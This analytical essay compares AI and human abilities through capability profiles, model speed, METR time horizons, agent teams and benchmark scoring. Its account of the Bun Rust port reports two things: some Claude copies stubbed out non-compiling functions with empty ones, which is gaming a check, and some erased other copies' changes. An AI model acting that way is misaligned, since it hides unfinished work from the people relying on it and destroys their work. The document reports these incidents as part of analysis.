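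Kelly expected that no single entity would ever do everything better than we do, because engineers have to make trade-offs. He observed that machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, but no one machine beats an average person at everything. But a trade-off limits what a designer can do with fixed resources, and a larger system can improve at every task at once. A system can also pass work to specialised programs. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, so whether Kelly was right may depend on what counts as one entity.

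Dominance is a demanding standard, and a system can be formidable without meeting it. A machine that surpassed every scientist and negotiator but could not interpret a cluttered photograph would not dominate people, yet it could still talk its way to freedom, as Vinge's prisoner did. Calling a system and people "not comparable" therefore doesn't imply that they are evenly matched or that the system is safe.

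### Who chooses the list

Dominance removes the need for weights, but someone still has to choose which abilities to compare. A commenter under Felten's post pointed out that we know which skills make a good centre fielder, and asked whether we understand the components of intelligence nearly as well.

Merging abilities can change whether one profile dominates another. If we average the second and third abilities in the example, the person's profile becomes (5, 5) and the model's becomes (9, 5). The model now dominates, although it is still just as bad at the third ability. Existing lists of abilities differ in what they merge. Hendrycks and colleagues score vision and hearing separately, while Burnell and colleagues put all the senses under perception. A system with excellent vision and poor hearing could pass on Burnell and colleagues' list and fail on Hendrycks and colleagues' list.

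Splitting abilities into narrower ones has the opposite effect. Suppose a system has a 95% chance of beating people on any given ability, and the results are independent. It then has about a 60% chance of beating them on every ability in a list of ten, but only about a 0.6% chance on a list of a hundred. Real abilities are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but a sufficiently detailed list will nearly always contain something people do better. For example, a sister can probably guess what her brother will say next better than any machine that has never met him.

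The list may also be too closely based on human faculties. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point and expect AI systems to have cognitive processes that people lack. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that another intelligence organises its knowledge using different distinctions from ours. A list of human faculties could then miss much of what that intelligence does.

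This is a serious problem for describing a strange mind, but less so for deciding whether it surpasses us. Adding an ability that only the machine has cannot stop the machine from dominating. Only an omitted human ability could do that, so the list has to cover human abilities thoroughly, and psychologists have studied those for over a century. A detailed list also provides stronger evidence than a broad one, because a system that dominates on the detailed list will dominate on every shorter list made by averaging its entries, but the reverse does not hold. The verdict therefore depends on the choice of list, but it is not arbitrary as long as people publish the list with the result.

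### Whether the older definitions already allowed for this

Bostrom's concept of quality superintelligence allows some unevenness. A very jagged system could qualify under Katja Grace's looser summary in *Superintelligence 5*. A stricter definition of Bostrom's, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, requires superiority in "virtually all domains of interest", so a system could still qualify with a few weaknesses.

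But someone has to divide human thought into domains and decide which ones are of interest, so the problem of choosing a list comes back. Some of the problem of weights comes back too, since a weakness in an important domain would presumably matter more than one in a minor one.

Speed superintelligence and weak superhumanity allow no such exceptions. Jaggedness therefore makes it harder to describe a model as a fast human mind than as a better mind with some gaps.

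### What a profile of accuracy leaves out

Grace compares intelligence to baking, where a better baker may work faster, make more cakes or make better cakes. A profile that records only accuracy covers only the quality of the cakes. Vinge's prisoner would have the same profile as an ordinary person if the tests had no time limit, so the profile would leave out weak superhumanity.

Burnell and colleagues leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they say researchers should measure it for every kind of task. A system that fixes a software fault in a minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Hendrycks and colleagues instead make speed one of their ten abilities. GPT-5 writes quickly, but their speed tests also include reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer, and it gets only 3 of the 10 points available,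 the same as GPT-4. A model's speed varies between tasks, so a single score for speed hides as much as a single score for intelligence.

A better profile would plot success against time for each ability, with a human curve beside the model's, so that readers could compare both speed and the highest level of success reached. It would also have to state the cost of each attempt, since Astra's best run on the ARC games cost far more per game than the human testers did.

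The number of copies belongs in a separate entry, because it depends on how many chips an operator can afford rather than on the model's weights. A thousand copies of the (9, 8, 2) model would have the same profile as one. They could finish a thousand separate tasks in the time one copy takes to finish one, but they might all fail at the same tasks.

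## Whether speed and numbers carry over to whole tasks

A model that writes thirty times as fast as a person won't necessarily finish a job thirty times as fast, and running a thousand copies won't necessarily make it a thousand times faster. Most jobs involve waiting, checking and correcting, and some steps can't begin until others are complete. To find out how much speed and extra copies help, we have to look at whole tasks as well as the rate of output.

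### How fast models write

*GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Sonnet 5*, a comparison by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives output speeds for September 2026. At their highest reasoning settings, Astra produced 52 tokens a second and Claude Sonnet 5 produced 79, or about 2,300 and 3,600 words a minute at three-quarters of a word per token. The table compares these rates with the rough human speeds used earlier.

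| Human activity | Words a minute | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 75 | 31 times as fast | 47 times as fast |
| Thinking in words | 150 | 16 times as fast | 24 times as fast |
| Reading | 250 | 9 times as fast | 14 times as fast |

These advantages are large, but far smaller than the million-fold speedup of Vinge's prisoner or the several orders of magnitude in Bostrom's definition. The faster model, Sonnet 5, is also the weaker one, scoring 38 on the company's index of general ability compared with 53 for Astra.

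Models read faster than the table shows. A model already has all the tokens of a prompt, so it can process them in parallel, but it has to write its own tokens one at a time.

On the other hand, the table overstates how fast a model delivers an answer, because much of what it writes is private reasoning. If Astra writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and then a 750-word reply, it takes nearly seven minutes, while a person could type the same reply in ten. The person would also need time to think, which typing speed doesn't measure.

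### A year's work in 11 days

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had copies of Claude translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the port took 11 days and cost around $165,000. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If he is right, the port was about 33 times faster, and 11 days is about a hundredth of the engineers' combined working time.

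Nobody has tested that estimate, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025. But his description of the process shows where the time went. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, then tried the method on three files before extending it to all 1,448. About 64 copies of Claude worked at a time. For each piece of code, one copy wrote it, two others looked for reasons it would fail, and another corrected it.

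At their peak the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI* reports that the writing stage took about two of the 11 days. None of the code worked at that point. The copies then had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors, followed by a long list of failing tests.

The token counts also suggest that writing was a small part of the job. The copies produced 690 million tokens, or about 680 for each of the million or so lines in the final version, although a line of code usually takes only ten or twenty. Over 11 days, that is about 730 tokens a second. Ten or fifteen copies writing nonstop at the speeds above could have produced that, so the 64 copies must have spent much of their time reading or waiting for programs to run.

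Having so many copies also caused problems. Soon after the main run started, some copies issued version-control commands that shelved or erased changes the others were making. Later, one slow search froze the shared disk for minutes. Some copies dealt with functions that would not compile by replacing them with empty ones. Sumner monitored the work for most of the 11 days and changed the copies' instructions when something went wrong.

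A port suits this method unusually well. The old program specifies exactly what the new one should do, different copies can work on most files separately, and Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks that worked for either language. Even so, 19 known faults got through, mostly where code looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. The team has since fixed them.

The port is evidence of speed rather than of a better mind, since people could have done it. But Sumner says they never would have, because it would have stopped all other improvements to Bun for a year. A large enough gain in speed can therefore make a project practical without making it easier.

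### What a time horizon measures

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has compared agents with people on over a hundred software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, and put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at around 110 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives later results and explains the method.

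METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete the tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, *t*. It then runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write it is

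*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

where *p* is the agent's chance of success and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* is 4 hours and β is 0.7, for example, the agent has about an 80% chance on one-hour tasks and a 20% chance on 16-hour tasks.

The formula does not include the agent's working time. An agent that finishes an eight-hour task in ten minutes gets the same credit as one that takes all day, provided both stay within the test's limits. An eight-hour time horizon therefore measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long or how fast it can work.

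METR says that agents are typically "several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete. It gives no exact figure because the time depends on the company running the model and on the software around it. Agents' speed advantage on whole tasks is much smaller than their advantage in typing speed, even though they also save time by looking fewer things up and often writing a program in one go.

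The human times are approximate too. METR's contractors are new to each task, so they probably take longer than someone who already knew the project would. METR also averages only their successful attempts, so a task's length does not reflect how many people failed at it. Researchers can therefore use the horizon to rank agents by the difficulty of the tasks they complete, but not to determine whether the hardest tasks an agent can do are harder or easier than the hardest a human can do.

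When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is probably because finding the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time requires both shorter and longer tasks. If an agent passes nearly everything in the test, only the few longest tasks show where it starts to fail, and one or two results can move the estimate by many hours. Adding longer tasks is expensive because several experts may have to spend days on each one.

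METR also doesn't count easily divided work as a long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them at the same time. Its long tasks are more like repairing a complicated system where each repair reveals another fault, so extra copies of a model should help least on them.

### What agents do with more time

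In 2024 METR compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, giving both the same amount of time. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. But the experts gained more from extra time. They scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and about twice as high with 32 hours spread over several attempts. The agents therefore resembled the quick lesser mind described earlier, which leads only when time is short.

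Later experiments have tested whether newer agents still level off. *ResearchGym* (2026), which gives agents research problems in AI, reports that most gains came early and that progress typically stopped after about nine hours. After that, the agents spent much of their effort on retries, debugging and near-repeats of earlier experiments. The researchers think the agents were losing track of their work as the record of it grew.

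*Into the Unknown* (2026) covers 135 submissions by nine agents on open scientific problems and finds no sign that longer runs produced better work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 and GLM-5.3 had the longest median run times, 19.5 and 13.9 hours, yet both scored among the lowest on the criteria specific to each problem. But the agents chose how long to run. If weak agents are also slow, long runs will tend to score worse even when extra time helps every agent.

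Experiments that change the time limit avoid this problem, and two of them found large gains. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write useful training data for other models. When it raised the Kimi K3 agent's limit from 45 minutes to three hours, the agent's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541 overall, and from 0.06 to 0.44 on the kind of data where it had done worst. The extra time mainly helped the agent set the right difficulty. Someone who saw only the 45-minute results could have mistaken a shortage of time for a lack of ability.

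In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), a machine-learning agent's results also improved steadily as its time limit increased. Its score after a given number of hours depended on how long it expected to have. An agent that expects a long run may explore more at the start, so the early part of a long run doesn't show how well it would do with a short deadline. A fair success-time curve therefore needs a separate run for each deadline.

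*OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, found that performance kept improving as the time limit increased, but by less with each increase. The time limit also affected how models compared. With an eighth of the full time or less, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points because it was better at using all the time available. More time occasionally hurt performance. On an aircraft design task, some agents kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one.

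These later results suggest that language models don't inherently level off early, though some agents do on some tasks. They don't show whether people would keep improving for longer, because people's progress can slow down too. The direct evidence that humans gain more from extra time comes from RE-Bench, whose agents used models that are now about two years old.

### Where finished work waits for people

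Agents often get human help on the long tasks they complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier sorted the sessions, and a one-line correction counted the same as extensive help. The figure also doesn't show how many of these tasks would have failed without help.

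By mid-August, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every workday of a human researcher, up from less than one before June. Very little of this work was high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time and to limit how fast research can go.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured something similar in ordinary software development. The study compared each of more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI coding tools with a similar developer a year earlier. With the tools, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but released only 1.3 times as many versions of finished software.

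The 180% rise in commits includes the most autonomous agents, but the 30% rise in releases does not. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not measure releases for these agents because the agents can't release software directly. Without them, commits rose by 140%, so most of the gap between commits and releases remains.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by how poorly AI output and human effort replace each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At that value, if code *X* and human effort *H* count equally, final output is

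*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

When *X* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by about 21%. Unlimited code would remove the first term and leave 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, so extra code can never raise output by more than 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but there is a limit to how far extra code can raise output for any weights.

Developers in the study chose whether to use the tools, so it was not an experiment. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, because an agent may write ten lines where a careful programmer would write two. The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no rise in the use of new apps. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

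These delays are evidence about the quality of a model's mind only when people step in because the model can't do the work. Demirer says in Eastwood's article that some of the delays happen for this reason. Others happen because a company requires a person to approve each change. Vinge's prisoner would also have to wait for that approval, however well they thought.

### Many attempts at one task

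Copies offer a way to raise the chance of success without a better model. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a success probability of *p* = 0.1 and the *n* = 20 attempts are independent, at least one succeeds about 88% of the time. Twenty copies could make these attempts at once, which would take no longer than a single attempt but use twenty times as much compute.

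The formula assumes that attempts fail independently, but copies share the same weights and often fail at the same things. For example, METR reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

With more attempts, GPT-5 would solve nearly all of the third of tasks with mixed results but none of the third it always failed, so its success rate would level off at about 67%. The true limit may be a little higher, because an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task would fail six times in a row more than half the time.

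Copies with the same weights can still catch each other's mistakes. In the Bun port, the reviewing copies saw only the new code, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. They caught faults the writing copies had missed, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. What a copy notices depends on its instructions and the text it is given, as well as its weights.

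Repeated attempts also need a checker that can tell which attempt succeeded. Without one, an operator who picks at random from twenty answers has the same 10% chance of being right as with a single attempt. Choosing the most common answer helps only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If 10% of attempts give the right answer and 30% make the same mistake, more attempts make the operator more likely to choose the wrong answer.

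An imperfect checker can fail in a less obvious way. Suppose it accepts every right answer and also accepts a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, and the operator keeps trying until it accepts something. The chance that the accepted answer is right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If *p* is 0.1 and the checker accepts one wrong answer in twenty, an accepted answer is right about 69% of the time. On a harder task with *p* = 0.01, this falls to about 17%. More attempts don't improve either figure, because they also produce more wrong answers for the checker to accept. Harder tasks therefore need better checkers, which helps explain why copies have achieved so much in mathematics, where a program can check a formal proof, and less in open-ended research.

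Even with a good way to choose between attempts, an operator on a fixed budget may do better with one long run than with several shorter ones. *OWE-Bench* tested two models with either one full-length run or two half-length runs, keeping the half-length run that scored better on practice cases. The selected run did not beat the full-length run on any of five tasks. This result is not evidence against running two full-length copies at once, which would take twice the computation but no extra time.

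### The part that cannot be split

When copies of a model split one task, the steps that have to happen in order limit how much time they can save. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967. If a fraction *s* of the work is serial, meaning that only one worker can do it at a time, and *n* workers divide the rest evenly, the task takes *s* + (1 − *s*)/*n* of its original time. The speedup is therefore 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*). When *s* is 20%, the speedup cannot exceed 1/0.2, or fivefold, however many workers there are.

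*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) also accounts for the effort of organising agents. In its code-review example, 20% of the work is serial and the agents lose 20% of their effort to coordination.

| Number of agents | Speedup with no coordination cost | Speedup with 20% lost to coordination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.22 |
| 8 | 3.33 | 3.08 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 3.81 |
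| Unlimited | 5.00 | 5.00 |

A faster model has an advantage over more copies here, because it also speeds up serial thinking. But it can't speed up anything that happens outside the model, such as a long test, a laboratory experiment or a colleague's reply. If waiting makes up 20% of the time a person needs for a task, a model that does the rest 31 times as fast finishes the whole task only about 4.4 times as fast. This may partly explain why agents that write so much faster than people are only several times faster on METR's tasks.

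In practice, agents spend more of their time coordinating as the team grows. *Avalon-M1* (2026) models this by assuming that each line of communication takes up a fraction *c* of an agent's time. If everyone talks to everyone, each of *n* agents has 1 − *c*(*n* − 1) of its time left for work. With *c* at 1%, agents in a team of 64 spend only 37% of their time on the task. The team's total working time peaks at about 50 agents and falls to zero at 101, because each new member past the peak takes up more of the others' time than it contributes.

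If agents report upwards in a tree instead, the average agent in a team of 64 keeps about 98% of its time for work, though a coordinator with many agents to supervise keeps less. Cutting communication may also lead agents to duplicate work or miss each other's errors. In any arrangement, a team can't finish a task sooner than a single agent if coordination adds at least as much time as the single agent would spend on the parts that can be divided.

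*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested this kind of problem with teams of agents that develop software together. Unstructured teams did not become more efficient in proportion to their size, and structured coordination kept communication overhead down. Sumner dealt with his version of the problem by banning the commands that interfered with other copies' work and splitting the copies among four separate working folders.

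*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats human judgement as the serial part of a project. Agents handle the routine steps, but a person has to decide what to do whenever something new comes up, and adding agents does not speed up those decisions. The paper's simulations work out the consequences of this assumption but do not test it. If it holds, operators get more from extra agents by taking on more routine projects than by trying to finish one novel project sooner.

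### Teams against single agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested Amdahl's limit directly by giving each team member its share of a task in advance and timing teams of different sizes. Teams gained the most speed on tasks with independent parts, less on tasks where some parts depended on others, and almost none on tasks where each step depended on the one before. Even on the most divisible tasks, the gains stayed well below Amdahl's limit.

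Teams may also succeed more or less often than single agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks. They gave each team the same total computation as a single agent, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

On financial analysis, teams with a central coordinator averaged 0.631, 80.8% higher than a single agent's 0.349. The team members could follow several lines of enquiry at once, while a single agent had to investigate sources one at a time and tended to search too narrowly.

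In a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. To build a particular wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A team had one member research the recipe and another check the stock of materials, although both pieces of information were immediately available, so only the third member did useful work. In software repair, teams did 2% to 15% worse than a single agent.

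Teams were more likely to hurt performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The researchers tested models from 2025, up to GPT-5 and its contemporaries, and used only 20 software tasks for each combination of model and team. Their statistical model explains little more than a third of the variation in results, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of the cases they held back to test it.

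Katja Grace argues that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can. On the financial task, the single agents had extra steps instead of extra members, which is roughly how a fast mind would compete, but they still did worse. Better instructions, such as to look at more sources before going deeper, might have closed the gap. But on this task, dividing the work improved the answers as well as saving time.

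### Copying, merging and bandwidth

Present systems can clearly be copied, which is one of the features Vinge considered essential to strong superhumanity. An operator can copy an agent in the middle of a task, because the record of its work so far is text and files. Each copy can then continue in a different direction from the same point, which no group of people can do.

Merging is much less developed. When the Bun port ended, no single copy held everything the others had learned. The copies shared only the finished code and the written guides. Developers can train a new model on the records of many copies, or average the weights of separately trained versions. Both methods can combine some skills, but neither joins two working agents into one with a record of what both were doing.

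Copies of a model can exchange more information per second than people can by talking, mostly because they write and read faster. At 52 tokens a second, an agent writes about 16 times as fast as people talk, and another agent can process the whole message almost at once. But the agents still communicate in ordinary text, and Kim and colleagues point out that compressing what each team member knows into messages loses information that a single agent would keep.

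The teams in these experiments communicated in words, which could lose a lot of information. With a vocabulary of around 130,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, while the network computes many thousands of numbers to choose it. Copies with identical weights could in principle exchange those numbers directly, since the numbers mean the same thing in each copy. That would be much closer to what Vinge had in mind.

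An operator can also start more copies for a large job and stop them afterwards, which loosely resembles Vinge's idea of a self that grows or shrinks to fit the problem. But if 64 copies each remember only their own part of the work, they don't form a single self, just as 64 engineers wouldn't.

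## Whether measured profiles say more than a single score

A capability profile is worth measuring only if it adds information that a single overall score lacks. Researchers have built profiles of language models and used them to predict which questions a model will get right. Other researchers have reduced each model to a single number and found that it accounts for most benchmark scores. Both results can be true because comparing models with one another is a different problem from comparing them with people.

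### From answers to abilities

A benchmark score depends on both the model's ability and the difficulty of the questions. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* compares this to judging a high jumper by the share of jumps they clear. An 85% success rate means little unless we know how high the bars were, but if we know the athlete can clear two metres, we can predict that they will fail at three. To build a profile, researchers have to work out how much of each ability every question requires.

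*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives rubrics for 18 demands that a question can make. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two, how unusual the question is and how much work it involves, can make a question harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy additions marked as one question are harder to get right than a single addition, but they don't require a better grasp of arithmetic.

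Each demand gets a rating from 0 (none) to 5 or more. In a classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks this way. On a sample that five people also rated, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the ratings those people agreed on.

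A model then answers the questions. To measure one ability, the researchers keep only the questions that demand no other ability at a higher level, and fit a curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the researchers had included each of the hardest questions 500 times, its score would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

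Anyone can compare the finished profile with the demands of a new question. A system with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) will probably fail a question with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is 2 where the question requires 4, and its strength in the third doesn't make up for that.

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models from three families. Larger models had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length were better at logic, quantities, abstraction and, more surprisingly, understanding other minds. A single score would not distinguish these two kinds of progress.

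### Six models with the same weak points

Most questions require several abilities, so the result depends on how those abilities combine. Suppose a model exceeds one demand by three levels and falls short of another by one. If strengths make up for weaknesses, its average margin is +1, which gives it a 73% chance of success on a standard logistic curve. If only the weakest ability counts, the chance is 27%. *Using profiles of cognitive capability* uses a compromise between these two rules, closer to the second, which gives 42%. It then estimates the abilities most likely to have produced a model's whole record of successes and failures, with a range of uncertainty for each.

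The researchers started with 18 abilities relevant to ordinary jobs and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate about 19,500 questions. They dropped two abilities because the raters disagreed too much. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because questions that demanded one ability in a group usually demanded the others in it too. The table shows the averages for the six models they tested.

| Ability | Questions that need it | Accuracy on those questions | Estimated level |
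|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general facts) | 99% | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 42% | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 100% | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Integrating information and control | 100% | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Episodic memory | 50% | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Action planning and simulation | 94% | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 92% | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 36% | 45.8% | 0.29 |

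The six models are strongest in facts, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and reasoning about actions and objects. This is roughly what Yann LeCun would expect of systems that learned about the world from text. Their profiles are similar, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 in action planning, while the other five models averaged about 1.5. Weak planning is therefore not a fixed limit of language models. The other five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini, are all well behind the leading systems of autumn 2026.

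The estimated levels differ far more than the accuracies do. The models correctly answered 58.8% of the questions that needed language and 57.3% of those that needed action planning. Such a small difference is expected because nearly every question needed both. The gap between levels 4 and 2 therefore depends heavily on how the method attributes each failure to the abilities the question needed.

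To check the method, the researchers invented 20 artificial test-takers with known abilities, simulated their answers and tried to recover the abilities from those answers. The estimates correlated with the true values at 0.84 on average. But the simulation combined abilities by the same rule as the method, so the check could not show whether real models combine them that way.

The simulation also showed that a test-taker's answers are much better for estimating its relative strengths and weaknesses than its overall level. When each test-taker had its own baseline, the estimated overall levels correlated at only 0.12 with the true ones. A baseline shared by all test-takers raised the correlation to 0.98. The shared baseline lets researchers compare models with one another, but because no people took the test, researchers can't use the profiles to judge whether a model's factual memory is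 above the human level or its planning below it.

### Scales based on people

Romero and colleagues want to solve this problem by tying each level to the proportion of people who could reach it. In Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, the difficulty of a question is

*L* = −log_*B*(*p*)

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly and *B* is the base of the scale. If *B* is 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1 and one in a thousand can answer a question at level 3. "Human-level" then becomes a position in a distribution, which avoids having to choose between an average adult and an expert.

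Because nobody has given these tests to a random sample of the world's population, the researchers took published results from school and reasoning tests, described the people who had taken them, and asked language models to estimate how everyone else would do. They checked this method by giving the models the results for one group, such as younger people, and asking them to estimate the results for the full sample.

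On one set of reasoning tests, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the group's unadjusted results. On an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted results. The language models' adjustments therefore seem to have made the estimates for the school test worse. Nobody can check the final step, which extends the estimates from the people who took a test to the whole world.

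Even so, the results suggest that profiles shouldn't be read as if every ability had the same scale. The researchers used the rubrics of Zhou and colleagues, who had assumed a base of 10 for every ability, and found that the best base was about 32 for the amount of work in a question, 5.1 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. At level 3, that would mean one person in 33,000 for work, one in 130 for knowledge and nearly everyone for comprehension. A model at level 3 in all three would therefore be very uneven relative to people, even though its scores were identical. After adjusting the scales, the researchers found that current models were further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

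Hendrycks and colleagues compare models with a well-educated adult, using tests adapted from those psychologists give people. They score each ability directly instead of inferring it from the demands of questions that mix several abilities. Anyone can go through their list of tests by hand.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
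| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total hides a large difference between skills that improved quickly and skills that did not improve at all. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90% on speed would gain nine points towards general intelligence even if it could not retain anything new between sessions. He points out that many models make up for this weakness with long prompts or by looking things up. His objection is to the total, since the separate scores show the zero for retention. No model newer than GPT-5 was scored, so we can infer little from the scores about the models of 2026.

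### One number for each model

The opposite approach is to ask how much we can predict while ignoring all these differences. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each model a single capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, α, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

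so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 would score 88%.

This formula puts GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4 on every benchmark with a positive slope. It would fit badly if models often had opposite strengths. The researchers fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. That figure is for the scores used to fit the formula, which are easier to match than new ones.

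They also tested whether capability could predict something outside the benchmarks. They fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using some of the models that METR had tested, and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. By their formula, GPT-5 should have a time horizon of about three hours, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes.

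The errors vary by model family. Claude models do better than predicted on a software benchmark and often worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model, and say they used one because it was the simplest method to try.

Rankings on different benchmarks tend to agree. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means both put the models in exactly the same order. For pairs of different kinds, such as a coding benchmark and a mathematics one, the median was 0.68, only slightly lower than the 0.79 for pairs of the same kind.

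### Principal components

Statisticians use principal component analysis to determine how many separate quantities a set of scores contains. The method finds the weighted sum of the scores that best separates the test-takers, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The table gives invented scores for four models and one person.

| Test-taker | Science exam | Puzzles | Sum | Science minus puzzles |
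|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 30 | 50 | −10 |
| Model B | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Model C | 70 | 80 | 150 | −10 |
| Model D | 80 | 70 | 150 | 10 |
| Person | 10 | 90 | 100 | −80 |

Among the models alone, the sums of the two scores lie 50 points above or below the average of 100, while the differences lie only 10 points either side of zero. Variance uses squared distances, so the sum contributes 4 × 50² = 10,000 units of variation and the difference contributes 4 × 10² = 400. The first principal component is therefore the sum, with 96% of the variation, and the second is the difference, with the other 4%. A model's sum is enough to estimate both its scores to within a few points.

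In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), the first component of real benchmark data captured about half the variance. It gave every major benchmark a similar positive weight, so it works as a measure of general capability. Models with a high second component were good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all Claude models, hence "Claudiness" in the title.

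The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Ho and colleagues later said the analysis found that two components explain most of the variance, but the second explains much less than the first.

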